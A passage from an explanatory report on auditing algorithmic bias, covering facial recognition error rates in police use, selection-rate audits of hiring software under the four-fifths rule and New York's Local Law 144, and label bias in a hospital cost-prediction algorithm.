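| Amazon | Not tested | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | Not tested | 22.5% |

The companies that Buolamwini and Gebru had named improved a great deal, while the two newly tested companies, Amazon and Kairos, did about as badly as the others had at first. This suggests that public criticism had an effect, although nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos earlier, so they may have been improving too. The second audit also reused the same politicians' faces, and a company could have tuned its product to similar photographs. Amazon objected, correctly, that guessing someone's sex is a different task from recognising a face, and neither audit could show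 how often a system would confuse two people.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) measured this on a much larger scale. Its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people from American government databases. Only the mugshots came with a record of race. For the other photographs, NIST used country of birth as a proxy for race and included only 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration.

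In one-to-one comparisons, false positives were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. False negatives varied much less between groups. In searches of American mugshots, African American women had the highest false positive rates.

The Security Industry Association, the industry's trade body, argues in *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* that the ratio between two groups' error rates can be large even when both rates are small. Only 4 of 116 algorithms tested on mugshots had a false match rate above 1% for any group. That is a reasonable defence of a passport gate, which makes one comparison per traveller, but a search compares a face with every image in the database. At a false match rate of 1% per comparison, a search of 180,000 images would return about 1,800 false matches.

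NIST has kept testing since then, and for searches it publishes false alarms and misses by sex and region of birth. The one-to-one summary in NIST's *FRTE Demographics* is dated March 2025. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a company that sells face comparison software, cites a result from the same month in the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. Two groups were furthest apart on the top-performing system: its false match rate for women from West Africa who were over 65 was 358 times its rate for men from Eastern Europe between 35 and 50. These groups differ in age, sex and region, so the ratio can't show which difference matters most, or how common false matches are in either group. Singal's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (2026) reported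 in September that the leading algorithms had changed but the disparities remained.

### Testing the UK Police National Database

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) is a useful example because it gives results at five thresholds. The laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, examined the software that police use to search the Police National Database. According to the *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, the database holds about 19 million custody images (photographs of people taken at police stations). Police run about 25,000 face searches on it each month.

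The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, who were actors, extras and police cadets. Of these, 168 described themselves as white, 111 as Black and 98 as Asian. The test database contained about 180,000 images, nearly all of them real custody photographs, with about 30,000 for each sex in each of those three ethnic groups.

The researchers ran 3,513 searches with the volunteer's own reference photograph in the database, to see how often Cognitec's software would find it. They ran another 3,914 searches with that photograph removed, so that any match would be wrong. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in all but three of the 3,513 searches. The next table shows the results with a threshold.

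| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.90, there were no false positives in any group, but the miss rate was still about 13% for Black volunteers, 9% for white volunteers and 2% for Asian volunteers. At 0.80, the software found 99% of the people it should have found, but nearly one in ten searches for a Black woman who wasn't in the database returned somebody else. The same error rate was only 0.4% for Black men, so the overall rate of 5.5% for Black volunteers was far from the rate for either sex.

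The ratio between two groups' error rates can be misleading about which setting is worse. At a setting of 0.80, the rate for Black women was about 100 times the 0.1% rate for white women. At 0.70, it was only about five times as high, but the gap had grown from 10 percentage points to 57.

The hundredfold ratio is also imprecise. The false match rate for white volunteers was 0.04%, with a standard error of 0.04 points, as would happen if a single volunteer accounted for every false match in that group. One more such volunteer could have doubled the rate. The gap between the groups is much more certain, because the rate for Black women was 9.9%, with a standard error of 2.6 points.

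The Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC) have refused to say which threshold police use. The Home Office says that, at the operational setting, the software returned the right person in over 99% of searches for people who were in the database. This fits the laboratory's results for a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, or for no threshold, but not for 0.85 or 0.90. The Home Office says the bias arises "in a limited set of circumstances", but those circumstances probably included normal use.

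### Raising the threshold and lowering it again

Police chiefs knew about the bias more than a year before the public did. Drawing on NPCC documents, Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the chiefs received the laboratory's findings in September 2024, and that the NPCC ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the NPCC reversed the decision the following month.

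It would help to know how many of the lost matches were correct. If the higher threshold was 0.90 and real searches went like those in the test, the software would still have found 92% of the people being searched for who were in the database. About 15% of searches would therefore have been for someone in the database, and most of the other matches in the original 56% would have been wrong.

But images from CCTV are often much worse than the volunteers' photographs, and a correct match on a bad image tends to get a low score. The higher threshold may therefore have caused the police to miss many real leads. The figures of 56% and 14% don't show whether it did, because they measure possible matches, not correct ones.

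The Home Office argues that wrong matches don't determine what police do. Police treat a result as intelligence rather than evidence, a trained operator and an investigating officer both compare the faces, and they are supposed to look for other evidence before they act. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, according to the documents that Wilding and Boffey saw. That is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't cover people whom police questioned and then let go.

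Pete Fussey, who once independently reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of the technology, told the two journalists that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. The campaign group Liberty (2025) called it deeply troubling that police had continued to use a system they knew was biased. In the data protection regulator's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (ICO, 2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said it was disappointing that nobody had told her office about the bias, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police.

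The Home Office also asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to investigate, and the inspectors reported in November 2026. According to CaraComp, they counted 291,341 searches in the year to 31 March 2026, 74% of which returned at least one possible match. That is higher than the 56% from before the threshold rose in 2024, so the stricter setting was probably not in force for most of the year. The inspectors confirmed the bias against ethnic minorities. They also found that some officers had relied on possible matches without enough other checks, and that forces did not always record their searches.

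These findings weaken the Home Office's argument, which depends on officers making those checks. When officers don't make them, people can be wrongly arrested. The Federation of American Scientists counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to face recognition as of March 2026, mostly of Black people.

Earlier in November, the government had promised new legislation. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced an independent watchdog, and the department's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) says the watchdog will have powers to enforce standards.

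### A replacement with a perfect score

The Home Office chose an algorithm made by Idemia for a new national face-matching service. The National Physical Laboratory tested it on the same volunteers for its report *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025). Idemia's scores use a different scale. The highest score for a wrong match was 3,051 and the lowest for a correct match was 3,981, so any threshold between them gave no errors of either kind for any group.

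This is a large improvement, but error rates still differ between groups at some thresholds. At a threshold of 2,010, the false positive rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women. At a much higher threshold, 7,727, the algorithm missed 9.8% of Black women and 4.7% of Black men. A Home Office spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that the new algorithm "has no statistically significant bias". In its own summary, the department more accurately says only that police can use the algorithm at settings with no significant variation between groups.

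Police may find it harder to choose such a setting. Their database is about 105 times as large as the one in the test, so the highest-scoring stranger will usually score higher. Blurred or badly lit probe images will lower the scores of some correct matches. The gap between 3,051 and 3,981 could disappear, in which case police would again have to trade one kind of error for the other.

The test also included only 60 Black women. If 1 in 20 Black women were prone to false matches, a random group of 60 would include no such women about 5% of the time.

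Small numbers also matter because the laboratory can rate a system as equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant, which is more likely in a smaller test. The 9.1% rate is nearly three times the 3.2% rate, but the laboratory's comparison across ethnicity and sex at that threshold was not significant (p = 0.068).

The same difficulty arose with live face recognition, which compares people walking past a camera with a watchlist. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) rated the system as equitable at a threshold of 55. At that setting, only three volunteers set off a false alert, even with a watchlist of 180,000 images. They were an Asian man, a Black man and a Black woman. Three cases are too few to establish a difference between groups or to rule one out.

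At a threshold of 50, with a more realistic watchlist of 18,000, the differences were significant and the laboratory rated the system not equitable. According to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), Essex Police paused its live deployments after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks.

### How much the training data explains

Error rates show that a system treats groups differently, but not why. Skewed training data is the usual explanation. If a developer trains a program mostly on white faces, it may learn the features that distinguish white people from one another and be less able to tell other people apart. It would then give higher similarity scores to photos of two different people from another group.

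The laboratory's two database tests help to narrow down the cause, because both used the same volunteers and almost the same set of custody images. When 2.7% of all searches gave a false positive, Cognitec's rates were 9.9% for Black women and 0.1% for white women. When 2% of all searches gave a false positive, Idemia's rates were 3.8% and 1.1%. Neither the photographs nor the make-up of the database can explain the difference between the products, so it must come from the algorithms, whether from their training data, their design or how the companies trained them.

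Other evidence suggests more directly that training data contributes to these gaps. NIST's 2019 study found that many algorithms developed in Asia had no large gap in false positives between Asian and white faces, presumably because their developers had trained them on more Asian faces. The study did not investigate causes, but Patrick Grother, who led it, called the result an encouraging sign that more diverse training data may help. After *Gender Shades* was published, Microsoft said that it had expanded its training data to cover more skin tones, and its error rate for darker-skinned women fell sharply. Microsoft had also improved the classifier, so the new data may not explain the whole drop.

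NIST and the laboratory were testing finished products, so they couldn't vary the training data alone, as Yahia and colleagues did with text.

The effect of the threshold is compatible with an explanation based on training data. When the threshold was lowered from 0.90 to 0.70, the false positive rate of Cognitec's software for Black women rose from zero to 71.6%, although its training data stayed the same. The higher similarity scores were also the same at every setting, and the threshold determined how many of them became false matches.

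Poor images probably add to the errors in real use, but they can't explain the gaps in the National Physical Laboratory's database tests, where the volunteers' photographs were generally good. Image quality has a clearer effect on misses. In the laboratory's live test, the share of people correctly recognised ranged from 84% to 93% between locations and dates, slightly more than it varied between demographic groups. The stored images can also be poor. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* reports that a review found a sizeable portion of custody images collected between 2019 and 2024 unusable for forensic face recognition.

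The make-up of the database affects who can be falsely matched, because a wrong candidate usually belongs to the same group as the person in the probe. If police arrest members of one group more often, they will hold more photographs of that group, and a search has more chances to pick one of its members. The laboratory removed this effect by balancing its test database, so its results can't show how large the effect is in practice.

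The National Physical Laboratory also examined how false matches depend on whom the police search for. With equal numbers of probes (the photos submitted for a search) from each group and a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the top-ranked false matches and white men 4%. When the researchers weighted the probes to reflect arrests in England and Wales, Black women's share fell to 9% and white men's rose to 29%. The laboratory concluded that the choice of probes can have a larger effect than bias in the algorithm. This is true of each group's share of all false matches, but Black women accounted for only about 1% of those arrests and white men for about 69%. Relative to how often police would search for people in their group, Black women would still be far more likely than white men to appear as a false match.

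## Comparing selection rates job by job: automated hiring

Audits of hiring software usually compare how often applicants from each group get through, rather than how often the software is wrong. The arithmetic is easy, but the answer can change completely depending on whether the auditor looks at one job at a time or adds many jobs together. (A separate kind of test sends in identical résumés under different names.)

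### The four-fifths rule

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who pass a given stage of hiring. Its impact ratio compares that rate with the rate of the most successful group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's impact ratio is their selection rate divided by the men's, or 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. That just satisfies the four-fifths rule, under which American federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb". A ratio below 0.8 can lead to an investigation, but the employer may still be able to show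 that the selection procedure is related to the job.

The ratio takes no account of how many people applied. If 6 of 10 men and 4 of 10 women get through, the ratio is 0.67, but one more successful woman would raise it to 0.83. Auditors therefore add a significance test, which compares the gap between two rates with the gap that chance would typically produce:

p̂ = (s₁n₁ + s₂n₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[ p̂(1 − p̂)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

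s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p̂ is the selection rate for both groups combined. If the groups had equal chances of selection, *z* would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about 5% of the time. Selection rates of 60% and 40% give a *z* of 0.89 with ten applicants in each group and 2.83 with a hundred in each.

The rule may soon lose some of its official standing. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC plans to rescind the interpretive parts of the guidelines that contain it. The agency projected a final decision in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. Other federal agencies could keep applying the guidelines, and the calculation is useful even without them.

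### How adding jobs together hides a gap

Suppose that two jobs each receive 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B.

| Job | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio of the less selected group | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First job | 60 | 40 | 0.67 | 2.83 |
| Second job | 40 | 60 | 0.67 | 2.83 |
| Both together | 100 | 100 | 1 | 0 |

Each job fails the four-fifths rule, and neither gap is likely to be due to chance, yet the selection rates are equal when the jobs are combined. Splitting the data by job reveals both gaps, unlike in the earlier example of experienced and inexperienced applicants, where splitting the data made a gap disappear.

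Combining results across jobs can hide a gap in one job even when no other job has an opposite gap. If a hiring tool selects 50 of 100 applicants from each group for each of nine jobs, and selects 60 of 100 from group A and 30 of 100 from group B for a tenth, the ratio of group B's selection rate to group A's is 0.94 across all ten jobs but 0.5 for the tenth.

### Hiring by computer game

The best evidence that this happens in practice comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which studied the hiring software of a company called pymetrics. Its clients had applicants play 12 or 16 online games that measured traits such as processing speed, altruism and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish two sets of players: at least 50 people already employed in the role (the positive examples) and random profiles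 from its own database (the negative examples). The model then scored each applicant between 0 and 1 and recommended those above 0.5.

This seems a promising way to avoid the problem at St George's, because a model given only data on how someone plays a game has no surname or birthplace to learn from. The company also tried to remove bias from each model. In a study that pymetrics paid for, outside researchers inspected seven models and found that the company had constrained them to avoid adverse impact. The company's own researchers later published selection rates for all clients combined, and found no difference large enough to prompt scrutiny under American law.

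Bommasani and colleagues obtained records of 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, under an agreement that did not let pymetrics veto the results. They first repeated the combined analysis and, like the company, found that every group passed. They then tested each position separately and counted adverse impact only if the impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant.

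| Group | Combined selection rate | Ratio to white rate | Positions tested | Adverse impact, before correction | Adverse impact, after correction | Share of group's applications to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1 | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% | 25.9% |

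The last column uses results corrected for the number of tests. After this correction, 82 positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. To match the selection rate of the most selected group in each position, the software would have had to recommend another 11,513 of the 39,986 applications from Black applicants. That is an average gap of about 29 percentage points, compared with less than 6 between Black and white applicants in the combined figures.

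Very few positions had a gap against white applicants, so this was mostly dilution, as in the example of ten jobs. Grouping similar jobs didn't solve the problem either. The 48 computing and mathematical positions had an overall impact ratio of 0.809 for Black applicants, which passes, but about one in six of those positions failed even after correction. Only architecture and engineering had overall ratios below 0.8, at 0.646 for Black applicants (8 positions) and 0.790 for Asian applicants (10 positions).

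Adverse impact by sex alone was rare, occurring against women in 17 positions and against men in one. But when the researchers split applicants by both race and sex, 43.8% of Black women's applications and 35.4% of Black men's went to positions with adverse impact against their group. Part of the increase over 25.9% may come from the method, because with more groups there is a greater chance that one will have an unusually high selection rate, and every other group's impact ratio depends on that rate.

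### Correcting for hundreds of tests

Testing every position separately produces false positives. Even if Black applicants were treated the same as others in every position, 772 tests at the 5% level would produce about 39 significant results by chance. Some of those positions would also fail the four-fifths rule, especially those with few applicants.

Bommasani and colleagues dealt with this using the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It sorts the p-values of all *m* tests from smallest to largest and finds the last one, in position *k*, that satisfies:

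p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k / m) × 0.05

That result and all those before it count as significant. For example, five tests might give p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.035, 0.045 and 0.60, with limits of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05 respectively. Four of the results are below the usual 0.05, but only the first two count as significant after the correction because the others exceed their limits.

The method is designed to keep the average share of false alarms among the surviving results to 5% at most. If it worked as intended here, only about 4 of the 82 positions would be false alarms. It reduced the number of positions with adverse impact against Hispanic applicants from 46 to 6, but most of the positions with adverse impact against Black applicants remained.

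It doesn't remove every source of false alarms, because each test still compares a group with whichever group had the highest rate in that position, and the highest of several rates is often partly luck. But if such luck explained most of the results, we would expect many more than 6 positions to remain for Hispanic applicants and many more than 4 for white applicants.

The researchers suggest that the uncorrected results, which gave the 17.6% figure, may be just as relevant to enforcement as the corrected ones. The correction is needed to estimate how common adverse impact is across hundreds of positions, but a regulator investigating a single job has run only one test.

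The difference between 10.6% of positions and 25.9% of applications may partly reflect the test's statistical power. A test is more likely to detect a gap in selection rates when a position has thousands of applicants, so the positions that fail will tend to be large. Smaller positions may have similar gaps that the test couldn't confirm.

### What could have caused the gaps

The records contain no race for about 60% of applicants. The researchers tested a position only if at least 30 applicants had reported their race, which left fewer than half of the 1,746 positions for Black applicants. They expect they undercounted the harm. They probably did undercount the people affected, but applicants who withheld their race may have fared better or worse than those who reported it, so the true ratio for any one position could be higher or lower than the measured ratio.

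The data also end in December 2022, and a company that screens résumés might get quite different results. Many of the applicants weren't American (London was the most common city), so the four-fifths rule would never have applied to some of these positions.

The most obvious possible cause is the choice of positive examples. If an employer's existing staff were mostly white, and white and Black players tended to play some of the games differently, a model trained to recognise the staff could favour white applicants even without data on race. But the study didn't retrain any models on different employees, so its results don't separate this cause from a problem with the games, the random profiles used as negative examples, or differences between the applicants. The study also had no measure of how well anyone would have done the job, and it couldn't establish whether pymetrics could have built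 a less discriminatory model that served the employer equally well.

When employers use the same supplier, an applicant who is at a disadvantage with one can also be at a disadvantage with others. The supplier stored each person's game results and reused them for 330 days, and some employers shared a model. Of the 522 people who applied to ten positions, only about 20 (4%) were recommended for none. But across all numbers of applications, complete rejection was more common than it would have been if each decision were independent. In an earlier experiment that sent invented résumés to 108 large American companies, rejections were close to what independent decisions would produce.

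At the researchers' request, pymetrics ran 939 applicants through 495 models, and 52 of them recommended even the least successful applicant. But in a simulation in which people applied to a plausible range of jobs, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected for every job below 0.1%. If the decisions had been independent, they would have needed 10.

### New York City's audit law

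Regulators could require tests like these, and New York City already requires a simpler version under Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes it as the first law in the world to make companies carry out and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms. Employers may use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested the tool within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

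The audit has to report results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. It gives each group's selection rate if the tool selects people, or the share of each group that scored above the overall median if the tool scores them. It also gives the impact ratios and the number of people left out because their race or sex was unknown. The law doesn't cover age or disability, and it sets no minimum ratio, so a company can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply.

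The median is a poor substitute for an employer's actual cut-off score. If a company interviews only the top tenth of applicants, two groups could have equal shares above the median while nearly everyone in the top tenth came from one group.

The law also allows the pooling that hid the gaps at pymetrics. An auditor can combine data from different jobs and employers, and Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's worked example appears to do so. Gerchick and colleagues examined 116 audits published up to November 2024 and couldn't tell which job the tool was for in 62% of them. Audits posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to include results from the same underlying analyses. A company can therefore post an audit that contains little or no data about its own applicants.

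Of the 116 audits, 53% contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. One audit can report dozens of ratios, some of them for very small groups, so this doesn't mean that half the tools were biased. The 53% figure is compatible with the earlier finding in *Null Compliance* that 96% of 386 published ratios were above 0.8. Some audits were uninformative because they used artificial test data, which the law permits when there isn't enough real data. At least one auditor used a random number generator to produce the applicants' scores.

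Missing information about applicants was a more common problem, affecting 83% of the audits. Gerchick and colleagues estimated how much it could matter by assuming that all *x* applicants of unknown race or sex belonged to one group. If the software rejected all of them, the group's selection rate would be as low as possible, and if it selected all of them, the rate would be as high as possible:

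selected / (applied + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applied + x)

If 40 out of 100 women are successful and the sex of another 50 applicants is unknown, the women's true rate could be anywhere from 27% to 60%. With the men's rate held at 50%, the women's impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2. In the worst case, 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. When the researchers assumed instead that the missing applicants were divided among the groups in the same proportions as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%.

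Most employers have published no audit. Consumer Reports' *New Research* gives an early count of 14 audit reports from 267 employers. This makes the published audits an unreliable sample. The researchers who made the count suspected that companies were posting favourable audits and withholding the others, since a bad result could invite a lawsuit. The low count doesn't prove widespread lawbreaking, because companies have considerable freedom to decide whether their software falls under the law.

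The city has done little to check compliance. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the Comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations among 32 companies, where the city's own review had found one. The Comptroller's summary, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the city had particular trouble identifying violations by employers that neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, which are the employers a law based on disclosure most needs to reach.

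### The lawsuit against Workday

Applicants can also try to get evidence through the courts. The leading case, *Mobley v. Workday*, concerns a company whose recruiting software handled more than 356 million applications in 2024. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) describes how the case began. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's tools and got none, and that some rejections arrived within hours. His résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which the plaintiffs say could have acted as a proxy for his race. They also allege that Workday trains its software on data about employers' existing workforces. Workday denies this and says its tools assess qualifications.

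The case has survived several attempts to end it. In July 2024, as Proskauer reports, the court accepted that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that use its software. The judge rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate, but let the plaintiffs argue that its tools had a disparate impact, which doesn't require proof of intent. In May 2025 she allowed people aged 40 or over to join a nationwide age discrimination claim, though Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the plaintiffs had to meet only a lenient standard. More than 15,000 people have joined.

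The dispute is now about whether the applicants can sue as a group. The plaintiffs asked for class certification in September 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday filed its opposition on 10 November and also asked the judge to break up the age group. The company argues that two companies built the three features at issue, that the features were trained on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. It concludes that its role would have to be judged job by job.

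The pymetrics study partly supports that argument, since one supplier's models had large gaps in some positions and none in others. But this variation is also a reason to distrust any reassuring average across all of Workday's customers. If the evidence must be specific to each job, an individual applicant will find it very hard to collect.

Workday makes a weaker argument from the plaintiffs' statements. It says the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and at nearly 500 that hadn't. People who join a lawsuit over rejection will nearly all report being rejected, so this comparison can't show whether the features changed anyone's chances. A better test would compare selection rates for all applicants to similar jobs, with and without the features.

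For the age claim, it may be impossible at present to calculate an impact ratio for older applicants. Workday says that the data it handed over contains no ages and that the plaintiffs' expert therefore did not analyse age. The court has not yet ruled on whether the software discriminates, and it will hear both of Workday's November filings on 9 March 2027.

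## Checking whether the label measures what it stands for

Selection rates don't show who should have been selected. Each training example's label seems to provide this information, but the label is often only a proxy for the real target. If it differs systematically from the target, for example by being too low for one group, the data has label bias.

To test for label bias, an auditor takes people to whom the model gave the same score, finds a second and better measure of what the score should capture, and compares that measure across groups. If a score means the same thing for everyone, the averages should be equal:

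E[Y | R, group A] = E[Y | R, group B]

R is the score and Y is the second measure. Each side is the average of Y among the members of one group who have that score.

Suppose a clinic spends $2,000 a year per illness on patients in group A but only $1,500 on patients in group B, who find it harder to get appointments. A model that predicts spending perfectly gives the same score, $6,000, to a patient from group A with three illnesses and a patient from group B with four. Its developers will find no errors when they compare its predictions with the bills of held-back patients, no matter how many they check.

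### Cost as a measure of illness

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) reported finding this fault in a widely used American system. Many health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to choose who gets them. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year in the United States.

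The software in the study used a patient's insurance claims from one year to predict their total medical costs in the next year. It did not receive the patient's race. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores, the inputs and the later health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital, covering 2013 to 2015. They compared patients with the same score, first by illness and then by cost.

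| Patients with the same score | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Costs the following year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Costs the following year, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |

The cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups, but Black patients at the cut-off had 26% more chronic conditions. They were also sicker according to blood pressure readings and laboratory tests for diabetes, kidney failure, anaemia and cholesterol.

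The two results are compatible because hospitals spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year. All the patients had insurance, so lack of coverage can't be the reason. The researchers suggest other reasons, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients, but they can't tell from their data how much each contributes.

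The tests in the last two sections would not have found this. Black patients made up 11.9% of the yearly records and 17.7% of those above the automatic cut-off, so they were about 1.6 times as likely as white patients to be selected. An auditor who applied the four-fifths rule would have calculated an impact ratio of 0.63 and suspected a bias against white patients. Comparing average costs would have been just as misleading, because they were higher for Black patients ($8,442) than for white patients ($7,540). Black patients were sicker overall, and the difference in costs was smaller than the difference in illness would justify.

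### Changing the label

The researchers used a simulation to estimate the effect on selection. Whenever a white patient above the cut-off was healthier than a Black patient below it, they swapped the two, continuing until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A hospital that fixes the software is unlikely to reach this figure, the study's best known, because the simulation used patients' actual health, which a model can only predict. The simulation also replaced white patients only with Black ones, even though some white patients below the cut-off may have been just as ill.

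In a second, more realistic experiment, the researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data, again without race, changing only the label. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%. "Avoidable costs" are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of patients |
|---|---|---|---|
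| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The choice of label alone nearly doubled the Black share.

The group chosen by illness accounts for about a quarter less of the total cost than the group chosen by cost, so the change is a disadvantage if the aim is to find expensive patients. There was some reason to predict cost, because these programmes exist partly to save money. However, the researchers cite evidence that the programmes don't reduce costs overall and work mainly by preventing medical crises, which is a reason to prefer one of the other labels.

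Doctors made the final decisions about enrolment, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had enrolled the same proportion of patients at each level of the score but picked them at random, the figure would have been 18.3%.

The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the company then tried a label that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

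### When the second measure is also imperfect

A chronic condition appears in the records only after somebody diagnoses it. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) lists underdiagnosis, caused by poor care and barriers to access, as a source of bias in medical labels. The Black patients in the hospital study made fewer outpatient visits than the white patients (4.3 a year versus 4.9) despite being sicker, so their doctors had fewer chances to find new conditions. If some conditions went undiagnosed as a result, the true gap in illness was larger than the measured one, and a model trained on diagnoses would still underestimate Black patients' needs. Laboratory results are a useful check because they don't depend on a doctor's diagnosis, although they exist only for patients whose doctors ordered the tests.

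*RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating medical AI before use, sets three conditions for the second measure:

- It must not be calculated from the training label, or from anything used to construct that label.
- A clinician must be able to defend it as a measure of need, as opposed to use of services.
- It must come from outside the data that feeds the model.

Diagnoses arguably fail the last condition in the hospital study, because the software's inputs already included diagnosis codes. Blood tests meet it better. Under the framework, the rank correlation between scores and need should be at least 0.70, and each group's average score should be within 10 percentage points of its average need. If two measures of need lead to different conclusions about the model, the hospital should look for a more independent measure instead of automatically rejecting the model.

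Other researchers have tried to compare labels before choosing one. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) reanalyzed the hospital data using AEquity, a method based on how easily a model can learn from each group's records. Among high-risk patients, its measure differed by 0.47 between Black and white patients when the label was total cost, but the difference was not statistically significant when the label was chronic conditions. This agrees with the original study. Among lower-risk patients, however, the differences were significant for every label, so the method doesn't show that chronic conditions are a fair label for everyone.

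Sometimes an organisation can't replace the label. Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for older Americans, uses predicted spending to decide how much to pay private insurers for each member. Reitsma, McGuire and Rose (2025), in *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment*, set fair spending targets for minority groups and adjusted the formula to meet them. In data on 4.4 million people, this did not compromise the formula's overall fit. Someone still has to decide what fair spending would be, because it can't be determined from past spending.

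### What American regulators require

The health cost study became a standard example of label bias, but US law on such cases has recently become weaker. A rule in the Federal Register (2024), under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, covers "patient care decision support tools". According to McDermott Will & Emery's *10 Takeaways From Section 1557 Nondiscrimination Protections*, it forbids healthcare providers to discriminate through such tools by race, sex, age or disability, among other grounds. A court later struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity, and the Department of Health and Human Services said in June 2026 that the rule's core protections remained in effect.

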